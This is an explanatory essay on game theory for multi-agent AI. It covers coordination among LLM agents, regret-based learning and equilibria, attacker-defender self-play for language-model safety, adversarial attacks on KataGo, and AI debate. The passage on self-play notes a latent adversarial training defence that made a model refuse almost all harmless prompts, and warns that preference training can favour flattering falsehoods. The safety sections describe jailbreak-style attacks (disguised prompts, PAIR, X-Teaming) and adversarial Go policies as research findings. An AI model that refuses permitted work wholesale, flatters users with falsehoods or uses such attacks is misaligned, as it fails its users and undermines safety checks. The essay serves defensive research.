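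Most pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, which worked with copies of itself. In one recorded game it noted in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, and its partner, GPT-5.2, took "on" to mean dog and called that the natural convention. Telling the models they were playing an identical copy generally didn't help. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and many models had no consistent code of their own.

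These results count against the expectation that miscoordination will fade as models improve. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best plan while several much stronger ones didn't. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. But the agents in these games can't talk beforehand. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with a common goal can usually coordinate if one announces its plan and the rest follow, so miscoordination is mainly a danger when agents have no time or channel to talk.

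As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short text, which told them to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. In Cat & Dog, the agents then consistently removed the wall. The text lowered the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less for models that wrote out their whole policy as code. In games where agents could have built up a convention as they played, the text made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option. The remedy also requires independent developers to agree on one text before their agents meet.

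## Do agents that learn reach an equilibrium?

Developers usually train agents by letting them play, scoring the results and adjusting their policies. When several agents learn at once, each one adapts to others that are themselves changing. In some games this process settles at a Nash equilibrium, and in others play cycles forever. Play averaged over the whole of training can also look like an equilibrium even though the final agents are far from one.

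### Regret

Researchers measure how well an agent has learned by its *regret*, which compares what it earned with what it could have earned against the same actions by the others. Let $a^t$ be the joint action in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, agent $i$'s *external regret* is

$$R_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\bigr],$$

the amount per round it would have gained by playing its best single action throughout. *Swap regret* allows a finer revision. For each of its actions, the agent may name a replacement and apply it in every round in which it played that action. If $\phi$ is the list of replacements, swap regret is

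$$S_i(T) = \max_{\phi} \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[u_i(\phi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\bigr].$$

In rock-paper-scissors, a uniform distribution over the six outcomes that are not ties is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. If two agents play each of these outcomes once, each agent has an external regret of 0 but a swap regret of 0.5.

This link between regret and equilibrium holds in every game. Let $\mu_T(a)$ be the share of rounds in which the agents played the joint action $a$. Grouping the rounds by joint action gives, for every fixed action $a_i'$,

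$$\sum_a \mu_T(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr] \;\le\; R_i(T).$$

If every agent's external regret shrinks to 0, this becomes the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. For swap regret, take a $\phi$ that replaces only the action $a_i$, by $a_i'$:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu_T(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\bigr] \;\le\; S_i(T).$$

As $S_i(T)$ shrinks to 0, this becomes the condition for a correlated equilibrium. The agents don't need to know each other's payoffs or aim at an equilibrium. The history approaches the set of equilibria but may never settle on one of them.

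Simple learning rules can lead to correlated equilibrium. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) proposed *regret matching*, in which a player switches to another action with probability proportional to its regret for not having used that action before. The paper proved that when all players do this, the history of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) gave a general way to turn a method with low external regret into one with low regret about replacing one action with another.

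Low swap regret takes much longer to reach than low external regret. With $N$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, standard methods bring external regret below $\varepsilon$ in about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, but the older methods for swap regret need about $N \log N/\varepsilon^2$. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a conversion that does not depend on $N$ directly. It turns a method that reaches external regret $\varepsilon$ in $M$ rounds into one that reaches swap regret of at most $\varepsilon + 1/d$ in $M^d$ rounds.

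Suppose each action is one setting of 1,000 on-off weights in a small network, so that $N = 2^{1000}$. Ignoring constant factors, reducing external regret to 0.25 takes about 11,000 rounds. The older methods would need more than $10^{300}$ rounds to guarantee low swap regret. The new one needs about $10^{16}$ to guarantee a swap regret of 0.5, which is half the range of payoffs. Dagan and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of rounds that is either nearly proportional to $N$ or exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

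### Low external regret can hide bad play

A history with no external regret can consist entirely of bad actions. The following example has the same structure as one in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012). Two agents exchange data over channel X or channel Y, and each earns 1 if they pick the same channel and 0 otherwise. Each channel also has a slow version, which connects just as well but earns its user 0.3 less. Slow X is *strictly dominated* by X, meaning that it earns less whatever the other agent does.

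Now suppose both agents use slow X in odd rounds and slow Y in even ones. Each earns 0.7 per round. Any fixed action would have matched the other agent's channel only half the time and earned at most 0.5. Neither agent therefore has external regret, even though every action they took was dominated. Both do have swap regret, because replacing slow X with X and slow Y with Y would have earned 0.3 more in every round.

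*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that this can happen even in routing games where agents' regret falls as fast as $1/T$. The proof uses learning rules chosen to produce this result, and many ordinary rules behave better. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in two-player games, strictly dominated actions die out if the agents only play actions that they regret not having played more. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) has a related result for agents that favour the action with the best record so far. If their play converges, it contains no action that is dominated given what the opponent actually does. So a bound on external regret does not rule out dominated play unless we also know something about the learning rule.

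### Average play and actual play

In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose both agents learn by *multiplicative weights*, a standard low-regret method. Each agent keeps a weight for each action and plays the actions in proportion to their weights. After every round it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what the action earns on average against the other agent's current policy and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two agents' probabilities of heads, and let $X = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $Y = \log\frac{y}{1-y}$, which are both 0 at the equilibrium. The rule then becomes

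$$X_{t+1} = X_t + 2\eta(2y_t - 1), \qquad Y_{t+1} = Y_t - 2\eta(2x_t - 1).$$

Close to the equilibrium, $2x-1$ is about $X/2$ and $2y-1$ is about $Y/2$, so

$$X_{t+1}^2 + Y_{t+1}^2 \;\approx\; (X_t + \eta Y_t)^2 + (Y_t - \eta X_t)^2 \;=\; (1+\eta^2)(X_t^2 + Y_t^2).$$

The agents therefore end each round further from the equilibrium than they started. A smaller learning rate slows this outward spiral but never reverses it, since $1+\eta^2$ always exceeds 1.

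The averages behave quite differently. Adding up the second update over $T$ rounds shows that the average of $2x-1$ is $(Y_0 - Y_T)/(2\eta T)$. Since $Y$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt T$, this tends to 0, and agent 1's average probability of heads tends to 1/2. Here is what happens when $\eta = 0.5$ and agent 1 starts at 0.6 and agent 2 at 0.5:

| Rounds played | Agent 1's probability of heads | Its average so far | Exploitability of its current policy |
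|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 34 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A policy's *exploitability* is how much more than the game's equilibrium value (0 here) an opponent wins by playing a best response to it. After 34 rounds, agent 1's average policy is almost exactly the equilibrium policy, but its current policy would lose nearly every round to an opponent that knew it.

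*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that in almost all zero-sum games with a fully random equilibrium, as in matching pennies, multiplicative weights does not stay near that equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies agents that learn at a fixed rate from the actions their opponents actually draw. It proves that such agents end up playing without randomness, though not always the same action.

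Low swap regret doesn't guarantee that play settles either. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* describes six agents, each with two actions, whose actual policies move chaotically even though their swap regret falls as $1/T$ and their average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The chaos requires starting points with an exact symmetry. When the researchers broke the symmetry slightly in simulations, the agents still didn't settle, and tiny differences in their starting points led to different cycles.

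A deployed model is one late policy from training, so guarantees about average play do not apply to it. A developer could restore the average by saving many versions of the agent and drawing one at random for each game, but this requires storing them all. The approach works in two-player zero-sum games, where, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note, the players' average policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player has any regret.

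In other games it can fail, because the agents' actions were correlated during training and drawing each agent's action separately removes that correlation. Suppose training in the server game produced a history in which both agents yielded half the time and each dared alone a quarter of the time. That history is a correlated equilibrium. If each company deploys its own agent's average, each agent dares independently with probability 1/4, so the server crashes one time in sixteen. The averages aren't an equilibrium, because against an agent that dares a quarter of the time, always daring earns 5.25 and always yielding earns 5.

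### Methods whose final policy converges

Some methods bring the current policy itself to equilibrium, a property called *last-iterate convergence*. In the *extragradient* method, an agent takes a trial step, observes the payoffs there, returns, and takes the real step using those payoffs. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, this multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$ each round. That factor is below 1 for any learning rate $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so the policies now spiral inward. *Optimistic* methods skip the trial step by assuming that payoffs will keep changing as they did in the last round.

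Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list both among the methods that provably converge in zero-sum games. The standard guarantees assume that both agents use the method, observe accurate payoffs and keep the learning rate small enough. Convergence can also be slow. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) points to a game with two actions per player that limits how fast the final policy of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge.

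Outside zero-sum games, the guarantees are weaker or narrower. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) shows that, for one family of optimistic methods in two-player games, either the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or their history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium in which an agent would lower its payoff by switching to any fixed action. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) concerns games in which the players' gains from deviating cancel out. The "linear" rate in its title means that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

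### Games in which learning settles

The oldest learning rule in game theory is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player best-responds to the frequencies of its opponent's past actions. Those frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in *potential games*, where a single function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff.

The players may do badly even when the frequencies converge. In an example from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, two players earn 1 and $\sqrt2$ if both choose L, $\sqrt2$ and 1 if both choose R, and nothing if their choices differ. If they begin with different choices, each eventually switches to match the other, but they always switch in the same round, so they never match. They earn nothing, even though their frequencies approach a Nash equilibrium in which each would earn about 0.59 per round.

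Low-regret learners avoid this trap because they must earn about as much as the best fixed action would have. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that the average policies of a broad class of these learners, including regret matching, converge to Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum and potential games. In other games, these averages can cycle. In Lloyd Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner earns 1, the loser earns 0, and both players earn 0 if they tie. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play all three actions equally often, but fictitious play typically cycles through the six outcomes that are not ties, staying at each for longer and longer. The average policies of low-regret learners in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's class approach either the equilibrium or that same cycle.

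Routing games are potential games, but agents that react too strongly can still fail to reach equilibrium. Suppose two identical routes each take $x^p$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the traffic uses them. An even split takes everyone $(1/2)^p$ hours. If every agent switches to whichever route was faster yesterday, they all take one route today and the other tomorrow, and every journey takes an hour, which is $2^p$ times as long. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that standard methods, including gradient descent, can produce cycles this bad, as well as chaos. The theorems that guarantee convergence assume a learning rate small enough for the worst possible congestion, which makes agents very slow to react to ordinary delays.

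Learning also affects which equilibrium the agents reach. In the earlier game with two detouring agents, an agent prefers the direct route unless the other detours with probability above 0.995. Both agents detouring is an equilibrium, but learning agents would reach it only if they started very close to it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that the equilibria that make standard price-of-anarchy bounds tight are similarly unstable, and that typical learners almost never end at them.

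### Why no rule works for every game

An agent's developer usually doesn't know what the other agents are trying to achieve. Game theorists call a learning process *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) showed that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

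*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) makes the argument using a family of three-player games, each with a single equilibrium. Changing the other players' payoffs moves a player's equilibrium probability across a range around 1/2, but the player's rule cannot depend on those payoffs. The rule must therefore prescribe no movement anywhere in that range, so near the equilibrium, the player's adjustment doesn't depend on the player's own probability. For play to return to equilibrium after every small disturbance, these responses must add up to a negative number across all players, but here they add up to zero.

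The theorem assumes smooth adjustment that depends only on the current policies. A later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that uncoupled players can reach an equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember some of the past. Two rounds of memory are enough to reach a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes, if the game has one. But *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in some games with $n$ players and two actions each, any uncoupled process needs a number of rounds exponential in $n$ even to come within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium. Typical games may be easier. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many players with few actions each, a simple rule finds a pure equilibrium in nearly all the games that have one.

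Another obstacle is computational. Finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems that can all be translated into the following puzzle. In a huge network of one-way links, every node has at most one link in and one link out. The goal is to start from a node where a path begins and find a node where a path ends, or another where one begins. A solution must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. "Complete" means that an efficient method for finding Nash equilibria would give an efficient method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. If learning agents quickly reached equilibrium in every game, simulating them would be such a method. This result concerns the hardest games, and particular games can be much easier.

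Milionis and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem that holds however long the process runs. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a continuous loop of equilibria, no deterministic, memoryless process converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point. In a wider family of games, the same holds for approximate equilibria with $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09, when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

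*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that the exact version relies on a strict definition of convergence and on a game with numerical coincidences that almost no game has. Without those coincidences, a process that picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it always converges. But computing the direction of the first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture, so far without proof, that any process that converges in all games is either intractable to compute at each step or would make all PPAD problems easy.

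### When actions change the state

Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in games given as a payoff table, but not in Markov games where the agents use *stationary* policies, which depend on the current state and not on how many steps have passed. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, with as few as two players who take turns. The result relies on an unproven conjecture if the agents need only do well on average over starting states, rather than from every state. By contrast, a single agent learning alone can find a near-optimal stationary policy efficiently.

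The proof relies on players taking turns. When only one player acts in each state, there is nothing to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem stays PPAD-complete when players act at the same time, in games where both players affect the rewards but only one affects how the state changes.

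Agents can avoid this difficulty by letting their policies depend on the step number. Daskalakis and colleagues give a method for learning equilibria in such policies from a number of samples that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, if the agents share a source of randomness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes other efficient methods, whose policies depend on the whole history of play. A network that sees only the current state and applies the same rule at every step has a stationary policy, so the hardness result applies to it.

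### What changes with neural networks

Most of these guarantees apply to policies represented as tables of probabilities. Low-regret methods rely on an agent's expected payoff being a linear function of its own probabilities, but a neural network's payoff is not linear in its weights. Gradient training changes the weights slightly in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, so it finds improvements close to the current policy. It may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would earn much more. Low external regret is therefore no longer guaranteed, and the history of play need not approach even a coarse correlated equilibrium.

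The way a network represents a policy also affects how fast it learns. The smallest possible network for matching pennies has one weight $\theta$ and plays heads with probability $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of agent 1's payoff is $2x(1-x)(2y-1)$. The factor $x(1-x)$ is 0.25 at $x = 0.5$ but less than 0.007 at $x = 0.993$, which agent 1 reached after 34 rounds in the earlier example. Its weight would change about 38 times more slowly there than at the midpoint, even while it was losing, whereas multiplicative weights has no such slowdown.

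Averaging policies is also harder with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights does not generally produce a policy halfway between theirs. A developer who wants the average policy therefore has to keep the separate versions. The 2026 results on optimistic learning, Markov games and chaos do not solve this problem, because they apply to policies represented as probabilities rather than as network weights.

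A developer can still test the final policies directly by freezing all the agents except one, training that one further, and measuring how much it gains. If it gains more than $\varepsilon$, the original policies were not an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. If it gains nothing, they may have been an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, or the extra training may have failed to find a better policy.

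## What does the equilibrium of an attack-and-defence game guarantee?

In most games, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium can do badly if the other agents don't play theirs. But in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against every opponent. Researchers who want AI models to resist misuse therefore often describe the problem as such a game, in which an attacker tries to cause harm and a defender tries to prevent it.

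### The minimax guarantee

Suppose a defender can screen each request with rule A or rule B, and an attacker can choose between two attacks. The table gives the probability that an attack causes harm.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rule B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A defender that always uses A can suffer harm with probability 0.6, and one that always uses B with probability 0.5. If the defender picks A at random with probability $p$, attack 1 causes harm with probability $0.1p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.4p$ and attack 2 with probability $0.2 + 0.4p$. Both probabilities equal 0.35 at $p = 0.375$, and at any other $p$ one of the attacks causes harm with probability above 0.35. The attacker can secure 0.35 against either rule by using each attack half the time. Neither side can guarantee itself a better result than 0.35, which is the *value* of the game.

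John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value. Let $L(p,q)$ be the expected harm when the defender plays $p$ and the attacker plays $q$. The minimax theorem states that

$$\min_p \max_q L(p,q) \;=\; \max_q \min_p L(p,q) \;=\; v.$$

On the left, the defender commits to a policy and the attacker best-responds to it. On the right, the attacker commits first. Since the two sides are equal, the defender loses nothing by revealing its policy in advance. If $p^*$ achieves the minimum on the left, then $L(p^*, q) \le v$ for every $q$, so the defender's expected loss is at most $v$ whatever the attacker does. This bound holds even if the attacker is irrational or doesn't know the game.

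A guarantee of 0.35 may still be unacceptable, because an attacker that can try five times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.65^5$, or about 0.88, if the defender draws its rule independently each time. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defender's probabilities, but not if it knows which rule the defender has drawn. In that case, the attacker can pick the better attack each time and cause harm with probability 0.54, which is worse for the defender than always using B.

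The guarantee also covers only the attacks in the table. If someone invents an attack that causes harm with probability 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B, it causes harm with probability 0.84 against the defender's mixture. The theorem still holds for the original game, but that game did not include the new attack.

### Language models that attack themselves

Developers usually make a language model safer by collecting prompts that draw harmful answers from it and training it to handle them, while attackers look for new prompts. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) argues for training attacker and defender together, so that each successful attack leads to a repair and the attacker has to find something else. The method, called Self-RedTeam, comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues,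 2025). It uses a single model for both roles, with different instructions for each.

A round starts with a harmful or harmless request from a dataset. The attacker rewrites it, disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A separate model then labels the prompt and the answer as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the defender refused. The defender scores for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker's score is the reverse. Because some prompts are harmless, the defender can't win by refusing everything.

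Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem for a simplified version of the game, in which the defender scores −1 for a harmful answer, at least 0 for a safe answer and exactly 0 for a refusal. Suppose that in some Nash equilibrium the defender answers a prompt $y_0$ harmfully. The attacker could hold the defender to −1 by always sending $y_0$, so the defender's equilibrium score is at most −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing every prompt, so it is not playing a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The defender therefore answers every prompt safely in any Nash equilibrium.

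If the defender's answers are random, the theorem limits only its average score, as Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC*. Suppose that, on one prompt, the defender is equally likely to give an ideal answer, which scores 1, or a harmful one, which scores −1. Its average score is 0, so an attacker already holding it to 0 with another prompt has no reason to switch to this one. The two players can therefore be in a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would sometimes answer this prompt harmfully.

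Wen and colleagues therefore use a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must best-respond to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe fallback answer that scores at least 0, the defender never gives a harmful one. The proof doesn't use the attacker, because the definition already requires the defender to choose a top-scoring answer to every prompt, and such an answer can't score less than the fallback. The hard part is training a model to do this. Wen and colleagues call exact computation of the equilibrium generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training separate attacker and defender models in turn.

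In experiments, self-play does make models safer. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks, and in some runs they added ordinary chat training to preserve the quality of conversation. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training | Harmful answers to WildJailbreak attacks | Harmful answers to HarmBench attacks | Suspicious-looking but harmless prompts answered | Win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions |
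|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, with chat training | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, with chat training | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Jaques's claim that the method is "95% safer" than standard training applies only to the best results on single benchmarks. On one benchmark, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to undisguised requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. For the four models that had already had safety training, the average relative improvement on harmful prompts was 33% to 45%.

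The claim that the model is robust to any attack depends on three premises: the judge recognises harm accurately, the game includes the attacks that the deployed model will face, and training reaches an equilibrium.

If the judge overlooks some type of harm, causing it doesn't lower the defender's score and finding it doesn't raise the attacker's, so self-play doesn't push either of them to change. Liu and colleagues found that the improvements persisted when they trained with a different judge and when other judges scored the attacks. The improvements are therefore unlikely to come from exploiting one judge's errors, though the judges may share some. The theorem's argument also requires that, on harmless prompts, the penalty for a harmful answer be larger than the reward for not refusing. Otherwise, a harmful answer scores at least as well as a refusal.

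Jaques expects joint training to push the attacker to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks." Liu and colleagues sorted the attacks by a list of 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender produced as much variety as if it had used 1.9 tactics equally often. The figure for the self-play attacker was 4.6, still a small part of the list. The training game also consists only of single prompts. X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over a whole conversation, succeeded in 76% to 88% of attempts against three Qwen models before self-play training and in 62% to 80% afterwards.

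Training seems to have stopped short of equilibrium, because attacks of the kind the game includes still succeed. PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, succeeded against the trained Qwen models in 11% to 19% of attempts, about half as often as before. It should never succeed at the equilibrium the theorem describes. Some of these successes may be due to differences between judges, but the defender had avoided harm in nearly every training round partly because its own attacker was limited. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one.

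### Winning half of all comparisons

Developers also use zero-sum games to train models on people's preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 1/2, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. This holds even when preferences are circular. If two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no ranking fits, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any of the three. In practice, developers penalise policies for moving away from a reference model, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this gives the game a unique equilibrium.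 The guarantee then applies to the win rate after penalties, so a rival far from the reference model may win more than half the time. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the preferred answers are safe. If most people prefer a flattering falsehood to every accurate answer, the equilibrium policy without penalties will always give the falsehood.

### Exploitability

A defender's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game the best possible attacker would earn against it. The defender's results against its training partner don't measure this. In the screening example, a defender that uses each rule half the time suffers harm with probability 0.4 from attack 2, so its exploitability is 0.05. Finding the best response is easy when there are only two attacks to compare, but in a large game it means following every way that play could continue, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible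 positions. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains an opponent to find the best response it can. In small games, the resulting estimates converged to the exact answer. In large games, the opponent learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns board games by self-play.

Let $u(\sigma,\pi)$ be what an opponent playing $\sigma$ earns against policy $\pi$, and let $v$ be the opponent's payoff in equilibrium. For any opponent $\sigma'$ that such a search finds,

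$$u(\sigma',\pi) - v \;\le\; \max_\sigma u(\sigma,\pi) - v \;=\; \text{exploitability}(\pi).$$

A successful attack therefore proves that a policy is exploitable by at least the amount the attack gains, but an unsuccessful search proves very little because it may have missed a better attack. An upper limit on exploitability would require a proof that covers every opponent. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small *duality gap*, a closely related measure, as a formal certificate of approximate alignment. But the duality gap also depends on the best possible opponent, so estimating it by search may give a number that is much too low.

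### Superhuman Go programs

Go is an unusually clean test of the minimax guarantee. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The rules fix every legal move and decide who wins, so there is no doubt about the range of attacks or the judge. The remaining uncertainty is whether training has come close to an equilibrium. If the players draw lots for colours, neither has an advantage, so the value of the game is a 50% win rate.

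KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and beats the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze its network and trained an opponent solely to defeat it. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game. The researchers blocked this tactic with a fixed rule and trained again. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

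Even amateurs beat the adversary at Go, but human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. An equilibrium policy would have withstood the attack, because the minimax guarantee holds even when the opponent knows the policy. Idealised forms of self-play converge to equilibrium, but often only when their policies are averaged over the whole of training, and KataGo is a single network from late in training.

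*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a program that used a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

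| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, late 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The attack that won 91% of its games induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and all the others were variants of the ring strategy. The program from the nine rounds had learned to beat nearly every earlier adversary, so a defender can learn to handle a fixed attack. But the new ring attack that beat it looks almost the same to humans as the ones it had learned to stop.

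The nine rounds also show why an unsuccessful search proves little. The programs from rounds 5, 6 and 8 held up fairly well against the adversaries trained to beat them. The adversary from round 9, which had trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that those programs were no more robust than the last one.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. The adversary that won 81% of games against a defender searching 512 positions won only 4% against one searching 4,096, and further training did not help. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring robustness partly by the computing power an attacker needs. A developer can estimate this without knowing the exact exploitability, although the estimate would fall if someone found a method of attack that needed less computing power.

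The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual strategies. They haven't tested this directly. As alternatives, they suggest methods that train against a population of opponents, and DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium in the board game Stratego.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later combined the two types of network and lowered the estimated success of the ring attack from 70% to 24%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they measured it on 24 existing games played by the original adversary and did not train a new adversary against their network. The earlier defences failed that test.

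Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. Unlike a Go program, a language model can refuse in uncertain cases, but a model that refuses too readily is useless. Liu and colleagues report that another defence, latent adversarial training, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B but also cut the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. To be both safe and useful, a model has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar, and an attacker can search for the cases it gets wrong.

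## Can honesty be made the equilibrium of a debate between AI systems?

Training an attacker and a defender together removes only the kinds of harm that their judge can recognise. This is a problem when a model produces work that no available judge can check, such as a long research report or a large program. Debate is a proposed way to help a weaker judge in such cases. A second model looks for flaws in the first model's answer, and the judge decides which of the two is right.

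### The proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. In one example, someone asks where to go on vacation, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each agent gains by raising whatever hurts the other's case.

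The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents will tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and self-play can find an approximate equilibrium. Developers would hold debates during training and could afterwards use the model's answers without a debate. In a first experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

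### What a weak judge can settle

For their theoretical argument, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can compute without limit. The range of questions $q$ that the judge can settle then grows with each turn:

- With no debaters, the judge can answer only the questions it can solve itself.
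- With one agent, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. The agent supplies a solution $x$, and the judge checks whether $H(q,x)=1$.
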